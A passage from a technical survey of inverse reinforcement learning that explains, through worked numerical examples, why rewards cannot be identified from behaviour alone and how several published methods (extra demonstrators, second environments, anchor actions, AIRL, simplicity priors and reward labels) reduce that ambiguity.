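Every reward fits, because for every reward there is some planner that turns it into the observed policy. An expert who always goes left in the two-step environment could be any of these:

| Planner | Reward | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| picks the highest return | A | competent and wants to reach G |
| picks the lowest return | A with its sign reversed | wants to avoid G and always fails |
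| always goes left | zero everywhere | has a habit and no preferences |
| picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for "left", 0 otherwise | likes going left for its own sake |

In general, a learner can't guarantee an expected loss below half of the largest possible loss, even by compromising. If each reward lies between −1 and 1, a route returns between −2 and 2, so choosing the wrong one can lose up to 4. Choosing by coin toss limits the expected loss to 2, and any other policy could have a larger expected loss.

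The learner could prefer the simplest explanation, measuring complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too:

1. A short program can apply any planner to its reward, so the policy is hardly more complex than the simplest pair that produces it.
2. Another short program can turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as the last two in the table. Degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as any pair can be.
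3. A pair that matches our own judgements about human irrationality is probably much more complex. It would have to specify, for instance, how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay, and why the shift is larger for chocolate than for wine.

The third step is a conjecture. The evidence is that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about which behaviour is irrational, and that nobody has found a formula for extracting preferences from behaviour. If the conjecture were false, the sensible pair would still be only as simple as the degenerate ones. The problem of reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, because changing "highest" to "lowest" in the planner and reversing the reward adds almost nothing to the program.

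There are several possible replies:

- Complexity depends on the programming language, and in some language the sensible pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but a designer would need to know the sensible pair already in order to choose that language.
- The measure could also count running time. This doesn't exclude the planner that always goes left, which runs as fast as the policy itself.
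- The learner could require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that one could use one degenerate pair in some states and another elsewhere, which spreads the complexity between the two.
- A learner with limited data has to predict new behaviour, and the sensible pair might predict it better. But a degenerate pair built from the same policy makes exactly the same predictions.

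A better reply is that people do infer each other's preferences and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about likely rewards and about what counts as roughly rational. Even the weak assumption that the expert does better than chance rules out the reversed reward and the zero reward. The reward of 1 for going left remains, because under it the expert is perfect. To exclude it, the learner must assume that the expert makes some mistakes or cares about where its actions lead.

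Information about how the expert decides could also help. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She might want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confidence that he has the better hand. An observer could tell which goal she has by seeing whether her decision procedure uses the cards or Bob's manner, provided the observer knows what the parts of the procedure refer to.

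### Which errors in the behavioural model are harmless?

Most IRL methods avoid the problem by fixing a behavioural model in advance. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses how wrong that model can be before the learner infers a wrong reward. It uses two standards for a correct reward. The weaker requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

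| Assumed expert | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | none | none |
| Boltzmann-rational | any, if the expert tries every action and takes the best ones most often | wrong temperature |
| Soft-optimal | some, but with no simple description | wrong temperature |

The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates departures from its assumptions better than the other models do. The expert's mistakes don't have to follow the exponential rule, as long as the expert chooses the best action more often than any other in every state. Systematic errors violate this condition. If a driver usually brakes too late, the learner will conclude that braking late is best.

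None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor. Suppose a soft-optimal expert with a temperature of one goes left 62 per cent of the time and discounts the final reward by 0.9, but the learner assumes 0.91. To fit the data, the inferred reward must make going left worth 0.5 more at the assumed discount. If only G and the move "right" carry rewards, all of these fit perfectly:

| Reward at G | Reward for "right" | Advantage of left at 0.91 | Advantage of left at 0.9 |
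|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 45 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 90.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The last reward favours the wrong route at the expert's own discount factor. The rewards in the rows differ by potential shaping with a discount factor of 0.91, and this shaping can change preferences at any other discount factor.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure such errors with a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that if the learner assumes a discount factor that is wrong by any amount, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5.

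The same is true of the dynamics when the reward may depend on the next state. If the learner believes that an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, and the reward is 1,000 for reaching X and −1,000 for reaching Y, the learner calculates an average reward of zero. If the true probabilities are 50.1 and 49.9 per cent, the average is actually 2. Dynamics estimated from unlabelled data nearly always contain errors of this size.

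A small error in estimating the expert's policy can also reverse the inferred preference. If we divided reward A by 100, a soft-optimal expert would go left 50.1 per cent of the time, or 49.9 per cent if we also reversed the reward's sign.

These are worst cases, and a learner that can rule out extreme rewards is much safer. If every reward in the discounting example lay between −1 and 1, the error in the discount factor could change the advantage of going left by at most 0.02. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must include the true reward.

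The error also cancels out if the learner plans with the same wrong discount factor, since going left is then the best action in every row of the table. This holds in general for a Boltzmann-rational expert, because the action that looks best to the learner is always the one the expert takes most often. Wrong parameters are therefore a bigger problem for learning what the expert values, which is Skalse and Abate's main concern, than for imitating the expert in the same environment.

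### Declaring how good each demonstrator is

Kim and colleagues place a declared limit ε on each demonstrator's shortfall, which is another kind of normative assumption. The limit defines a set of acceptable rewards for each demonstrator, and the learner takes the intersection of these sets. Adding demonstrators can shrink this intersection but never enlarge it. The method makes no assumption about the pattern of mistakes, so it allows systematic ones.

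Suppose a route has three junctions and turning left is best at each. Three drivers each turn right once, at different junctions, and lose 0.1 by doing so. Each driver's declared limit on total loss is 0.1. These limits rule out a reward that makes right better by 0.1 at the first junction but keeps left better by 0.1 at the other two. Under that reward, the driver who turns right at the second junction would lose 0.1 there and another 0.1 for turning left at the first, and the total of 0.2 exceeds the limit.

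This is how a poor demonstrator can help to exclude a wrong reward. Under any reward,

demonstrator's shortfall = truly optimal policy's shortfall + truly optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator.

Suppose that under a wrong reward, the truly optimal policy falls short of the optimum by more than δ but still outperforms some demonstrator by at least ε − δ. That demonstrator then falls short by more than ε, so the learner rejects the reward. Kim and colleagues prove that if some demonstrator rules out each such reward in this way, the truly optimal policy falls short by at most δ under every remaining reward. This holds even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal.

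The limits alone do not determine which turn is better in the example. A reward that makes right better by 0.05 at every junction also satisfies them, because each driver loses only 0.05 at each of two junctions. Kim and colleagues choose among the rewards that satisfy the limits by maximising the demonstrators' average lead over a baseline policy, such as one that acts at random. This makes left better by 0.1 at every junction, so the learner drives better than any of the demonstrators. Without the limits, the same rule could have put the whole reward on one junction and made the learner indifferent between the turns at the other two.

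In one experiment, the learner had to cross a grid with 20 portals, and each demonstrator knew how to use only one of them. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fits the demonstrators' average behaviour, which stayed poor.

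In a second experiment, a language model learned from five demonstrators, each limited to one of five arithmetic tools. The model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, worse than the 50 per cent a constant reward would achieve.

The main weakness is that it is unclear how to choose the limits. In the grid experiments, every demonstrator had a limit of 0.1, regardless of how many portals it knew. When the right limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. But measuring performance usually requires knowing the true reward.

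The learner cannot tell from the data whether the limits are too strict. In an endless discounted task, a constant reward satisfies any limits, so the intersection is never empty, even if the limits exclude the true reward. A driving examiner could supply realistic limits, but would have to judge the drivers by the reward the learner is trying to infer.

### Demonstrators of unknown skill

In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to estimate each demonstrator's skill from the data. They assume that every demonstrator mixes the same two kinds of behaviour, optimal and suboptimal, and that a demonstrator's skill α is the share of its recorded steps that are optimal. The data identify which demonstrator produced each trajectory, which unlabelled data usually don't.

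Suppose one manoeuvre occurs only in optimal driving, and Anna performs it 4.5 times as often as Ben. Another occurs only in suboptimal driving, and Anna performs it an eighth as often as Ben. Then α_A = 4.5 α_B and 1 − α_A = (1 − α_B)/8, which gives skills of 0.9 for Anna and 0.2 for Ben. The calculation requires manoeuvres that occur in only one kind of driving, and Pan and colleagues assume that these exist.

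It also requires the learner to know which kind is which. If we swap the labels, the same data give Anna a skill of 0.1 and Ben a skill of 0.8. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same reversal, and here a little outside information resolves it. Pan and colleagues ask an expert to check the predicted labels of five recorded steps, and they report that checking one step works about as well.

The LEOS-IL method trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each step and converts the classifier's output into a probability that the step was optimal. The learner then practises in the environment with a reward calculated from this probability, while the classifier continues to improve.

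The experiments used four simulated robots, with six demonstrators for each. When the demonstrators' skills were between 0.1 and 0.9, LEOS-IL earned at least twice the return of every other method that used the same mixed data. When their skills were between 0.05 and 0.15, the demonstrators were harder to tell apart, and at first only 43 to 79 per cent of the steps that the classifier marked as optimal were optimal. That share rose to between 88 and almost 100 per cent during practice.

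The test conditions favoured the method. All the suboptimal steps for a given robot came from one partly trained policy, whereas human demonstrators make different mistakes. The experimenters also set the share of steps treated as optimal during practice to the true average, which a user would not know.

### Copying the wrong cue

Even a perfect expert can mislead a learner that doesn't know what the expert was responding to. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. The expert brakes for pedestrians, but the light is on during most of the braking, so a learner may learn to brake in response to the light instead.

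Suppose a recording of 1,000 moments includes ten stops, and the expert brakes for ten moments at each. The brake light turns on one moment after the expert presses the pedal and off one moment after the expert releases it. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on would be wrong only in the first moment of each stop and the first moment after it, so it would match the expert in 98 per cent of the recorded moments. When this policy drives, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after someone has braked.

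The demonstrations do contain evidence that the expert brakes for pedestrians rather than in response to the light. At the start of each stop, there is a pedestrian, the light is off and the expert brakes. But only ten of the 1,000 moments are like this, and a network may find the light easier to detect than a pedestrian. If the light had no delay, so that it was on exactly when the expert braked, no number of demonstrations would separate the two explanations.

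Interaction without rewards can help in two ways. By pressing the pedal at random, the learner can discover that braking turns on the light. This makes the light a suspicious cue, but it does not prove that the expert ignores it. Drivers do look at the gear display, which is also an effect of their earlier actions. The learner can also try the light-copying policy and compare the results with the demonstrations. The expert's trajectories include stops and the learner's don't, so occupancy matching would reject the policy without needing a reward.

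Interaction cannot distinguish between policies that produce the same trajectories under normal conditions. For example, two policies might differ only when the bulb is broken, and then only the expert could say which is right.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) summarises a method by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine. The learner separates its observations into distinct factors, trains a policy that can work with any combination of them as possible causes, and tries out combinations in the environment to find the right one. With 20 factors there are about a million combinations, and to choose among them the learner needs either rewards from its trials or answers from the expert. De Haan and his co-authors tested the method only in simplified settings that imitate the natural problem.

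Knowing the misleading cue in advance makes the problem easier. *Fighting Copycat Agents* deals with learners that infer their previous action from several past observations and repeat it. Because the cue is known to be the previous action, the paper's method needs no interaction during training.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, present an algorithm for settings where the experimenter can control how an episode starts. In the driving example, the experimenter could start some episodes with the light on and the road clear, which breaks the usual link between the light and pedestrians. The algorithm uses such starts to decide which observations to hide from the learner, without using rewards or questioning the expert. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never hides an observation that influences the expert.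 They tested it on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and moving a jointed arm.

### Experts with private information

Sometimes the learner cannot observe the cue the expert acts on. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that a learner that clones the expert then takes each action as often as the expert does, on average, across all the situations that look the same to the learner.

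This average can be much worse than ignoring the expert. In one of their examples there are four doors. The first needs a code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their positions change in every episode. The expert knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. The learner doesn't know, so it opens one of the three at random and earns −2/3 on average. It could have earned 1 from the first door, but the expert never demonstrates the code.

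In a second example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end, and only the expert can see which end. The expert goes left and right equally often, so a learner that copies it picks a direction at random at each step. If the ends are ten steps away and the learner can see one step ahead, it takes 81 steps on average to first see an end, compared with nine if it walked straight in either direction.

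Weihs and colleagues solve this by having the learner imitate the expert only where the learner's own observations are enough to predict the expert's action. Everywhere else, it learns from rewards. A learner without rewards can do only the imitation part. It might find the code by exploring the four doors, but it wouldn't learn that the first door is worth opening.

Private information can also distort the inferred reward. Suppose the expert in the two-step environment hears a traffic report each day and always takes the better route, which is the left one on 62 per cent of days. A learner that cannot hear the report might conclude that the expert is soft-optimal and values going left by 0.5 more. This situation fits the economists' model with hidden shocks, but the learner's conclusion is right only if the reports affect the payoffs as that model assumes. For instance, the model assumes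 that the shocks are independent, which is false if the same traffic jam lasts several days.

### When imitation is still possible

A learner can sometimes imitate an expert who sees more than it does. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a test that uses a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to everything it directly affects. The graph includes the reward, even though the learner never observes it. The test removes the arrows leaving the action and checks whether some set of observed quantities blocks every remaining path between the action and the reward. If one does, the learner can earn the same average reward as the expert by copying how often the expert takes each action given those quantities.

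Suppose a driver sometimes pulls over on hearing a siren, and the learner has cameras but no microphone. There are three possibilities:

- The siren affects the driver but has no effect on whether pulling over is useful. No path connects the action to the reward once its outgoing arrows are gone, so copying the driver's average behaviour works.
- The siren comes from an ambulance, which also determines whether pulling over is useful. The path runs from the action back through the siren to the ambulance and on to the reward. If the cameras show the ambulance, the learner can block the path by taking the ambulance into account.
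- The cameras show neither the siren nor the ambulance. The path stays open, and imitation can fail. If an ambulance is near 10 per cent of the time and the driver always responds correctly, a learner that pulls over at random 10 per cent of the time is right only 82 per cent of the time.

The test is exact for a learner that knows only the graph. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim show that when the test fails, numerical data from the demonstrations can sometimes still make imitation possible. For example, if the reward depends only on the distance to the car in front, and the learner records that distance, it can look for a policy that produces the same distribution of distances as the expert's. Any such policy earns the expert's average reward, whatever the expert saw. Reward-free interaction helps because the learner can try a policy and measure the distances it produces.

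Interaction can also reveal some of the graph's arrows, such as the one from the brake pedal to the light, but not the arrows into the reward, because the reward is never recorded. Someone has to assume what the reward depends on before the learner can use the test.

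## Does an inferred reward hold in a new environment?

Suppose someone changes the two-step environment so that "right" leads to G instead of L. Under reward A, the true reward, going right then returns 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, while going left still returns 1. Under reward B, the shaped version of A, going left returns 1 and going right returns 0.5. A learner that inferred B would keep going left and get 0.5 less true reward per episode than it could, although B fits everything the expert did in the old environment.

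B goes wrong because it attaches its extra reward to the action "left". A learner could instead have attached it to arriving at G, by whatever route. That reward would have been equivalent to A in both environments, because the bonus would also have applied to the new right-hand route. In the old environment only "left" led to G, so no recording from there could show which version was correct. More unlabelled data from the old environment would only confirm that "right" used to lead to L. Unlabelled data from the new environment would show where "right" leads now, which the learner needs for planning, but it would not show which reward to use.

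Economists often face this problem when they predict the effects of a new rule. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tax on currency trades. The tax changes the outcome of each trade, so knowing how investors trade today is not enough to predict how they would respond.

### Watching the expert in a second environment

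Demonstrations from the new environment would distinguish reward A from reward B. With a temperature of one, a soft-optimal expert with reward A goes left 62 per cent of the time in the old environment and 38 per cent in the new one. With reward B, the expert goes left 62 per cent of the time in both.

The learner can also calculate differences in reward from the two policies. Let x be the immediate reward for "right" minus the reward for "left", and let y be the reward at G minus the reward at L. In the old environment, the log-odds of going left are y − x = 0.5. In the new one, both moves lead to G, so the log-odds are −x = −0.5. Therefore x = 0.5 and y = 1, as in reward A. If "left" led to G with probability p and "right" with probability q, the learner could use these values to predict that going left would be better by (p − q)y − x.

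A second expert with a different discount factor would work just as well, even in the old environment. If that expert discounted the final reward by half, the log-odds would be y/2 − x = 0, and the expert would go left half the time. Solving this together with y − x = 0.5 gives the same answer.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result for two soft-optimal experts who share a reward in endless discounted tasks. A change to the reward can stay hidden only if it is potential shaping for both experts at once. That requires potentials Φ₁ and Φ₂ with

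γ₁E₁[Φ₁(s′)] − Φ₁(s) = γ₂E₂[Φ₂(s′)] − Φ₂(s)

for every state and action, where E₁ and E₂ are averages under the two environments' dynamics. If only constant potentials satisfy these equations, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant.

The theorem assumes that both experts have the same reward, that each is soft-optimal in its own environment, and that the learner knows their temperature and discount factors. The experts could be the same person at two times, such as a driver before and after a road closure, provided the driver has adapted to the change. Rolland and colleagues show that similar results hold for bonuses other than entropy, but the learner still has to know which bonus applies.

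A learner can partly check these assumptions without seeing the reward, by testing whether a single reward fits both experts' policies. With 18 states and 5 actions, the two policies contain 144 independent probabilities but the reward has only 90 numbers, so if the experts had different rewards, usually no single reward would fit both. The check is useless in the two-step environment, because four numbers can always fit two probabilities.

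### Checking the environments in advance

Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to verify as stated, but Rolland and colleagues turn it into a calculation. They write the equations above as a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and one column for each state in each environment. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2S − 1, where rank is the number of independent rows and S is the number of states. The matrix contains only dynamics and discount factors, so a learner could use unlabelled data from two environments to find out whether demonstrations in both would be worth collecting.

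Suppose there are two rooms, X and Y, and at each step the agent can stay or move to the other room. Two experts have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9.

- Staying in X gives −0.5Φ₁(X) = −0.1Φ₂(X), so Φ₂ is five times Φ₁ in X. Staying in Y gives the same relation there.
- Moving from X to Y gives 0.5Φ₁(Y) − Φ₁(X) = 0.9Φ₂(Y) − Φ₂(X). Replacing Φ₂ with 5Φ₁ turns the right-hand side into 4.5Φ₁(Y) − 5Φ₁(X), so Φ₁(X) = Φ₁(Y).

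Only constant potentials remain, and the rank is 3, as the condition requires. If both actions moved the agent to the other room, the rank would be 2 and the two experts would not be enough.

When the experts differ only in their discount factors, the condition becomes the one Cao and colleagues found for identifying a state-only reward from a single expert. An environment where day and night states strictly alternate therefore again fails to meet it.

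Estimated dynamics complicate the calculation, since tiny errors can make dependent rows look independent. Rolland and colleagues provide a safety margin based on the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to losing another independent row. The true matrix has the required rank if this value exceeds

ε · √(2A) · (the larger discount factor),

where A is the number of actions and ε bounds the error in each action's estimated transition matrix. In the two-room example, the condition is safe as long as no transition probability is wrong by more than about 9 percentage points. If the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.91, the limit would be about 0.2 points.

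Cao and colleagues warn that similar environments also make the inferred reward unstable. In the two-step environment, experts with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91 would differ by only 0.24 percentage points in how often they go left. Detecting that difference reliably would take more than 300,000 demonstrations from each expert.

Rolland and colleagues calculated the rank for 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the condition held for every pair. It also held for a ten-by-ten grid where the probability of a move going astray differed between the two environments, and for one grid with two discount factors. In both grid tests, the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant. These tests used the experts' exact policies, so they confirm the algebra but don't show that a realistic number of demonstrations would be enough.

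### Predicting behaviour without the full reward

In many environments, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, whose next value depends only on its current value, not on the agent's actions. For a farmer, the weather is such a variable. A farmer who enjoys sunshine and one who doesn't would plant the same crops if their rewards were otherwise equal, because neither can change the weather.

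We don't need the missing information to predict what the farmer would plant in a climate with more rain. We would need it if the farmer could choose where to buy land, because that choice would affect what weather the farm gets.

Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for when such ambiguity is harmless. Suppose a learner knows the policies of two experts in different environments and wants to act in a third. Every reward that fits both experts leads to the correct soft-optimal policy in the third environment if and only if observing an expert there would not narrow down the reward any further. The test compares the ranks of two matrices, so it needs the dynamics of all three environments but no reward or demonstrations from the third.

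Watching one expert in the original two-step environment is not enough to predict behaviour after the rerouting, because demonstrations from the rerouted environment would rule out B. Once the learner has watched experts in both versions, it knows x and y, and an expert in a third version with different probabilities of reaching G and L would add no information. The learner still doesn't know whether G and L are worth 1 and 0 or 11 and 10, but this doesn't affect any choice between the moves.

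In one of Rolland and colleagues' two experiments with exogenous variables, a random wind pushes the agent in one of four directions on a grid with 400 states. Each expert faced a different distribution of winds. Adding experts narrowed down the reward until there were four experts, after which adding more made no difference. The learner still hadn't identified the reward, but it could train a correct policy for other wind distributions. Rolland and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that the number of experts needed depends on the number of wind directions.

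The second experiment models a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. With two experts, there were 800 unknown potentials and only 552 independent equations, which left 248 degrees of freedom instead of the one that an identifiable reward would leave. Even so, the condition for predicting the firm's investment held in a third environment where productivity was much more volatile.

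The firm's reward was fully identifiable when the learner correctly assumed that it was a weighted sum of the firm's output, its existing capital after depreciation, and its investment. The learner recovered the weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly, with no unknown constant, because no combination of these features gives the same reward everywhere. The rank calculation shows whether the weights on a given list of features would be identifiable, but not whether the true reward depends on those features alone.

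Observing two experts with different discount factors in one environment can also be enough to predict how experts with other discount factors behave. Rolland and colleagues prove that this works if one action commutes with all the others, meaning that the agent ends up in the same place whether it takes that action before or after another. In a grid, "up" and "down" commute except at the edges, where a wall can block one of the moves. The prediction still worked in their grid, so the condition is not necessary.

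### Choosing which environments to test

An exactly optimal expert provides less information per environment. In the rerouted two-step environment it would always go right, which shows that x is positive but not how large it is. If an experimenter could vary the probability that "right" leads to G, the expert would switch routes at a probability of one half, which would reveal that x is half of y.

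Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, develop this idea for rewards that depend only on the state. They accept that no experiment can reveal the units of the reward or a constant added to it, or rule out a constant reward. All other ambiguity can be removed by an experimenter who is free to choose the dynamics:

1. Put the states in pairs, and let the agent choose in each state between staying and moving to its partner. The agent's choices show which state of each pair has the higher reward. One environment can test all pairs at once, and repeating the test with the winners eventually finds the best state. The same procedure finds the worst.
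2. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying forever and a gamble that leads permanently to either the best state or the worst.
3. Where the agent takes the gamble, lower the chance of the best state, and where it stays, raise it. Each round halves the range of possible rewards for every state.

If the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, a state worth 0.3 is as good as a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the best state and a 70 per cent chance of the worst. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, about 27 environments are enough.

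Few experimenters have this much control. Someone studying a mouse can move the walls of a maze but can't make a corridor lead to the opposite corner. For experimenters who must choose from a limited set of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that always picks the environment guaranteed to exclude the most rewards, whatever the agent does. To match the best possible choice of n environments up to a small error, the rule needs more than n environments, but only by a logarithmic factor.

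Amin and Singh tested the greedy rule on simulated ten-by-ten mazes in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. After 25 mazes, the largest error on any square averaged 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. The best result from a single maze had an error above 5, even though they used the true reward to select it from many mazes and settings.

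The experimenter can calculate how many rewards each maze excludes without knowing the true reward, but can less easily tell whether the agent behaves optimally in each maze. A real mouse needs time to explore a new maze, and its early mistakes would exclude the true reward. The experimenter would notice this error only if the observations eventually excluded every reward except constant ones.

### Fixing the reward of one action

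Economists usually observe people in only one environment and cannot move them to another. Their standard solution is to use an anchor action in each state, whose reward the analyst already knows. Kang's example is John Rust's study of bus maintenance, where the anchor is replacing the engine. The analyst specifies the cost of a new engine instead of estimating it from behaviour.

Let b be the anchor action in state s. Rearranging the soft-optimal policy formula for b, with a temperature of one, gives

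V(s) = r(s, b) − log π(b | s) + γE[V(s′)],

where the average is over the states that b can lead to. The learner knows everything here except V, and there is one equation for each state. Discounting guarantees a single solution. Once the learner has V, the formula for the reward gives the value of every other action.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. This is true in the original environment, where some reward fits the expert's policy whatever the anchor values are, but in a new environment the anchor values can change the predictions. Suppose the analyst in the two-step environment sets the rewards for "left", G and L to 0, 1 and 0, as in reward A. The expert's policy then implies a reward of 0.5 for "right", and the analyst correctly predicts that the expert will prefer "right" after the rerouting.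 If the analyst sets all three to 0 for convenience, the implied reward for "right" is −0.5 and the prediction is wrong.

An analyst cannot detect a wrong anchor from behaviour in the original environment. Detecting it requires either outside information, such as an invoice for the engine, or demonstrations from a second environment.

### Assuming that only states have rewards

A state-only reward seems suited to new environments because it cannot reward an action for where that action led in the old environment. If the true reward is state-only and the environment meets Cao and colleagues' condition, one expert is enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

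Reward A is not state-only. The state-only reward that fits the expert's original policy makes G worth 0.5 more than L. After the rerouting, both moves lead to G, so a learner using this reward is indifferent between them, although "right" is better by 0.5. This reward is less harmful than B, but it misses the same fact about the expert.

Adversarial IRL, or AIRL, which Fu and colleagues proposed in 2017, tries to separate the state-only reward from the shaping during training. According to Kang, it scores each transition from s to s′ by

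f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g is the reward that should work elsewhere and h is meant to absorb the shaping. A classifier built on this score learns to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of the current policy, while the policy learns to produce transitions that the classifier takes for the expert's. This requires interaction with the environment but no reward labels.

Kang works out what the method has learned if training ends perfectly. The classifier can no longer separate the two sources, and this happens when f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability. A learner could have obtained that quantity by counting the expert's actions. Any further knowledge about the reward has to come from the way f splits into g and h, and Kang finds that the split is reliable only under four conditions:

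- the true reward depends on the state alone;
- the dynamics are deterministic;
- the transitions connect the states sufficiently and the data cover them;
- training reaches the exact solution.

Random dynamics are a problem because f should depend only on the state and action, while h(s′) varies with the next state. Cao and colleagues point out that Fu and colleagues did not state precisely how the agent's actions enter the condition about connections between states. In an environment with only one action, random transitions could connect all the states, but the agent would have no choice of action, so its behaviour would reveal nothing about the reward.

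Unlabelled data can show whether the dynamics are deterministic and the states well connected. A learner can test whether any state-only reward fits the expert's policy, although one always does in the two-step environment. Perfect training is the hardest condition to confirm. If the classifier is right only half the time, the policy may match the expert's, or the classifier may be too weak to find the differences.

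### Preferring simple explanations

Some expert behaviour makes sense only if the reward changes over time, as when a commuter drives to work in the morning and home in the evening. Letting the reward change at every step increases the ambiguity, because a different potential can then be chosen freely at each step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) considers two ways to choose among the rewards that fit a soft-optimal expert.

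The sparsity prior picks a reward that changes as few times as possible. The algorithm finds the longest final stretch of the task that one fixed reward can explain, then does the same for each preceding stretch until it reaches the start. This provably gives an explanation with the fewest possible changes. Part of the proof argues that the choice of reward for a later stretch cannot shorten an earlier one. It adjusts the reward only at the last step of the earlier stretch, which would itself be a change. The conclusion still holds, because adding the same potential at every step of that stretch keeps the reward fixed.

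More than one reward can have the fewest changes. If the last stretch lasts only one step, for example, the learner can add any amount to each state's reward at that step and shape all earlier rewards to cancel the effect on earlier choices. The policy and the number of changes stay the same. The algorithm then picks one of many rewards with equally few changes, and these may lead to different policies in a new environment.

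The rank prior assumes that the reward at every step is a weighted sum of the same few features, but it doesn't specify those features in advance. Finding the smallest number of features is difficult in general, so Shehab and colleagues solve an easier optimisation problem instead. They report that, in several grid environments, both priors gave more transferable rewards than existing methods did.

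Neither prior can separate A from B, since A and B are each a single fixed reward. The learner can measure how simple an explanation is without knowing the true reward, but it can't check whether the true reward is simple. For example, a commuter who changed plans several times might by chance have taken a route that a single change of plan would explain.

### Adding reward labels or comparisons

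Direct information about the reward can resolve ambiguity that behaviour leaves, but only if it concerns the right part of a trajectory. Labelling the total returns of "start, left, G" and "start, right, L" would not distinguish reward A from reward B, because both rewards give these trajectories returns of 1 and 0.5. Shaping never changes the ranking of complete trajectories from the same state. If two such trajectories come from the old environment, asking a person which is better therefore adds nothing to what a soft-optimal expert's policy reveals.

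Labels on single steps are more useful. If someone reports that G is worth 1 and L is worth 0, the learner knows that y = 1. It can then use the expert's policy to work out that x = 0.5 and make the right choice after the rerouting. In an endless discounted task, labelling one action in each state is equivalent to an anchor action, so an environment with 100 states would need 100 labels if the learner knew nothing else about the reward. Features reduce this number because each label then gives information about many states.

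Comparisons of partial trajectories can also work, because shaping changes the returns of two fragments by different amounts if they have the same length and starting state but end in different states. If a person scored how much better one fragment was than the other, 99 such comparisons could link all 100 states and determine the reward up to a constant. The person must judge only what happened within each fragment. If they also considered how promising the final state was, they would add its future value to the score, and the effect of shaping would cancel again.

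A yes-or-no answer is enough if the question matches the decision, such as whether "start, right, G" is preferable to "start, left, G". Knowing only that G is better than L would not tell the learner what to do after the rerouting, because x could still be positive or negative. The trajectory "start, right, G" is impossible in the old environment, so the learner would have to describe it or record it in the new one. Unlabelled data from the new environment can supply such trajectories, and the person's answer adds the missing information about the reward.

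## How can a learner act while the reward is ambiguous?

If nobody can supply the missing information, the learner still has to act. Suppose that, after the rerouting, both moves in the two-step environment lead to G, and that A and B are the only rewards the learner still considers possible. The table shows what three policies would return. A policy's shortfall is how far its return falls below the best possible return under the same reward.

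| Policy | Return under A | Return under B | Average return | Smallest return | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always right | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin toss | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A learner that gives A and B equal weight and maximises its average return has no reason to prefer any of these. One that maximises its smallest return goes left, and one that minimises its largest shortfall tosses a coin.

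Maximising the smallest return can make the learner change its choice when a constant is added to every policy's return under one reward. If B gave an extra 1 for either first move, left would return 2 and right 1.5, so B would favour left by the same amount as before. But the smallest return would be 1 for left and 1.5 for right, so the learner would switch to right. It can avoid this by comparing each policy's return with that of a fixed policy under the same reward, because the extra 1 then cancels. The expert's policy is an obvious one to use.

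### Beating the expert under every reward in a class

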